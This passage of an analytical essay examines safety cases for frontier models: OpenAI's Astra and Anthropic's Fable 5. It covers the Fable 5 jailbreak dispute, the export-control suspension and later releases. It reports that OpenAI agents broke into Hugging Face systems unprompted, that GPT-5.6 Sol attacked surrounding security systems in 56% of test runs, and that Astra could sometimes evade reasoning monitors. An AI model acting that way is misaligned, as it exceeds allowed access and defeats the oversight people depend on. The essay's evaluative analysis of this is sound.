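Astra also raises a problem for the claim that only one pathway matters. During an earlier cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, although no malicious user had told them to. OpenAI therefore treats unauthorised actions by the model as a second pathway to severe cyber harm, and any limit on total risk has to cover both pathways. OpenAI built a test in which models facing very hard tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never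 did.

For the second pathway, OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read the model's reasoning. It disclosed that Astra controls what its reasoning reveals better than its predecessor did, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. By reporting this result, OpenAI recorded a defeater against its own argument. In a revision on 9 September, it also added a warning about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same warning applies to searches for universal jailbreaks.

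On 29 September OpenAI also added an appendix to the card on Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. A safety case written for people typing requests would need new evidence to cover such a product, because an always-on agent gives an attacker a different way to use the model.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. These decisions are evidence that the company will accept some commercial cost for safety, although holding back a model before launch is easier than taking it away from paying customers.

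Google DeepMind's published argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro is closer in form to a safety case. Outside reviewers examined the argument in April 2026. But it argues that the model lacks the ability to secretly pursue its own aims, so it would not justify releasing a model that is dangerous when users jailbreak it.

The table sets the ASL-3 report and *Path to Astra* beside the two statements that Anthropic made about Fable 5 in June 2026.

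| | ASL-3 report (2025) | Fable 5 statements (June 2026) | *Path to Astra* (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission about jailbreaks | Testers found a few that might be effective | Someone will probably find universal ones | More findings will need a response |
| Claim about breadth | Effective public universal jailbreaks will rarely be available | Those that remain are narrow or very expensive | None |
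| Claim about monitoring | Slower classifiers and outside firms look for jailbreaks | Logs help to catch successful attacks quickly | Monitors consider more context for high-risk users |
| Claim about response | Many fixes take 1 to 10 days | Action on the worst cases starts once Anthropic confirms them | A team responds around the clock |
| Main evidence | Testers' hours, block rates and quality of answers | Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak | The model's own refusal rate |
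| Main gap | An acceptable level of risk | The narrow jailbreaks that testers found before launch | The effort needed to jailbreak the complete system |

None of the three is a full safety case. The ASL-3 report comes closest because it has an objective, a scope, and an argument that connects them to evidence. Each developer says its safeguards are enough without saying how much expected harm would be too much.

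### Fable 5's release and suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones. Anthropic thus relied on safeguards to identify those requests and on an inability argument for the older model that answered them.

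Outsiders questioned the jailbreak claims almost immediately. CyberScoop observed that Anthropic had reported finding no universal jailbreaks in testing but had not said whether testers found partial ones. It added that researchers had consistently jailbroken older models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 within days, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. The two sides had no agreed definition of a jailbreak that could settle the dispute.

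Others thought the safeguards were already too strict. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said the filters appeared quite sensitive and could frustrate users, though it described Anthropic as intellectually consistent in using them. It objected more strongly to the separate safeguards on using Fable 5 to develop advanced AI.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

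Anthropic said the letter cited national security authorities but gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said officials had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic was contesting the order, so its account may not include everything the government knew.

Anthropic defended the release by arguing that its safeguards and monitoring made Fable 5 about as risky as models already in use. Its own staff, the US government, the AI Security Institute and private organisations had together tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic concluded that any remaining jailbreaks should be narrow or, if universal, require a lot of resources to produce. It also expected monitoring to detect successful attacks quickly so that it could shut them down.

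The last step is a marginal-risk argument with a different baseline from the one in the ASL-3 report. In 2025 Anthropic measured added harm against the tools attackers had in 2023. It compared Fable 5 with models on the market in 2026, which left out any risk those models had already added.

Anthropic also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. That would hold if the recall rule applied to all models, since testers can find some weakness in nearly any of them. A rule that covered only models with exceptional abilities would affect far fewer releases. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

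On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported the return and a new classifier aimed at the technique that had prompted the controls.

By then Anthropic had given a fuller account of the bypass, which came from researchers at Amazon. The technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The later account sounds more serious, although the company may not have seen all of Amazon's evidence on the first day.

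Anthropic then tested other models, and several found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as part of their safety margin.

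The new classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, and Anthropic had said that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass. For the tasks in Amazon's report, a user may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The classifier would reduce risk only if the technique could also get Fable 5 to do something that Opus 4.8 cannot.

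According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers considered the safeguards strong even without the new classifier, which makes it less likely that the directive reflected a technical finding that Fable 5 was poorly protected. The model may still have been too dangerous to release, because even very strong safeguards can leave too much risk on a very dangerous model.

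### Which claim the Amazon report challenged

Amazon's finding is consistent with the claim that the remaining jailbreaks are narrow or very expensive. Anthropic had predicted that people would find narrow ones, and it says this was one.

The finding may still weaken the evidence for that claim if Anthropic's testers missed the technique in thousands of hours of testing. CyberScoop's question about partial jailbreaks is therefore important, and Anthropic did not answer it in either June statement. If Anthropic had confidentially given the government a list of the known narrow jailbreaks before launch, officials could have checked whether this one was new.

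Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is also limited because it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and the technique could unlock more than those show. Two models may find the same flaws in an easy program even if only the stronger one can find any in a well-defended system. If the technique also worked on harder targets, an attacker could have used abilities that no other public model had. This is probably the best technical argument for the government's caution, whether or not officials had it in mind.

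Testers could settle the question by applying the technique to flaws that only a model of Fable 5's ability can find. The flaws should be recent enough that no model has seen them in training. OpenAI built one of its capability tests for Astra this way, using 20 serious vulnerabilities that had only recently become public. If the technique failed on such a set, or Fable 5 did no better with it than Opus 4.8, Anthropic's description of the technique as minor would be much more convincing.

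The episode offers little evidence about whether monitoring would catch a real attacker. Anthropic said it learned of the technique through the government and Amazon's report, and did not mention an alert from its own systems. But the researchers appeared to be doing defensive work, and they are not the people Anthropic most needs its monitors to catch.

The speed of the repair is also hard to judge. Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days after the directive, longer than the 1 to 10 days it had estimated in 2025 for most classifier adjustments. But the classifier may have been ready much earlier, since Anthropic could not restore access until the government agreed. A slow repair also exposed nobody to extra risk, because the model was offline.

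No one can conclude much from the absence of reported disasters in the three days before the suspension, either. Even if Fable 5 enabled an average of one catastrophic attack a year, there would be a 99% chance of none in the first three days. These events don't show whether either side was right about the danger.

### Whether agreed conditions would have changed the outcome

Suppose that Anthropic and the government had agreed on the following steps before launch:

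- When someone credible reports a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic limits the affected abilities within a day.
- CAISI tests within a week whether the jailbreak gives attackers anything that they cannot get from other models.
- If it does, and Anthropic has no working repair, Anthropic suspends the model.
- If it does not, Anthropic restores normal service.

Based on Anthropic's findings, Amazon's report would have triggered the first two steps and then the last. Most users would have kept access to the model, and testers would have had a deadline for resolving the dispute over severity.

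The first step would be difficult. Anthropic could not just send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, because a jailbreak prevents the classifiers from recognising them. It would have to restrict something it can identify reliably, for example by offering programming only to verified customers until CAISI had finished. That would still inconvenience many people, but far fewer than suspending the model.

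These conditions would not have addressed the actual order, which depended on users' nationality. The only reason Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for Americans was that it could not tell them apart from everyone else. If it had been able to verify its customers' nationality, the order would have cut off foreign users and left the model available in the United States. For this order, working identity checks might have made more difference than a better argument about jailbreaks.

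A safety case that Anthropic wrote alone would probably have changed little. It would not have bound the government, and officials who doubted the company's safeguards would have had reason to doubt its withdrawal conditions too. A joint agreement would have more influence, though a government might reasonably refuse to give up its power to act outside the agreed conditions, because those conditions can cover only the dangers that people have thought of, and a government needs some way to respond to others.

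After the controls ended, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. It also proposed a shared voluntary standard for leading developers, and said strong regulation should eventually make such rules binding on all of them. With earlier access, the government could test a model's safeguards before the public depends on the model. But none of these promises specifies when a developer should withdraw a model.

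Anthropic's draft severity scale would fill part of that gap, though it covers only reported jailbreaks. Amazon's technique would receive the lowest rating if it gave attackers nothing new. Officials would want a say in the scoring, because Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute and has an interest in how it rates such cases.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic has released two more versions of the model since the suspension. It described Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, as its most capable model up to then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, again with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public model.

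The second release came 12 weeks after the first, and the third came 10 weeks after that. In 2025 Anthropic promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year and to reconsider the main threats before releasing a significantly different model. With releases this frequent, the second promise matters much more. A month-long search for jailbreaks would take up nearly half the time between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and testers who began after Fable 5.1 came out would soon be examining an outdated system.

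Some of the changes affect the safety argument even if the safeguards are just as good. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5. An automated search for jailbreaks would therefore cost a fifth less if its only expense were using the model. Fable 5.2 also produces text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, so an attacker could make more attempts in the same time.

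Access to the less restricted version has widened as well. Mythos 5 went first to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two recently expanded verification programmes. This gives legitimate researchers the help that Fable's classifiers block. It also increases the number of accounts that an attacker could steal or obtain under false pretences, so the argument now depends more on the ASL-3 report's claim about trusted customers.

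Anthropic also has to decide whether each new model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, called these assessments "a function of vibes", meaning that the company collects a lot of data and then makes an intuitive judgement. He thought most of the resulting decisions were good, and agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached Anthropic's second threshold for biological risk. But he disputed the company's decision on one of its thresholds for autonomous AI.

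The biology results illustrate the complaint. Anthropic had teams of specialists complete difficult research tasks with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

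Mowshowitz asked what higher result would have crossed the threshold. Without such a figure, Anthropic could accept a modest increase with every release and never have to stop. He expects that some model will eventually bring a sudden jump in ability, and is not convinced these tests would reveal it before release.
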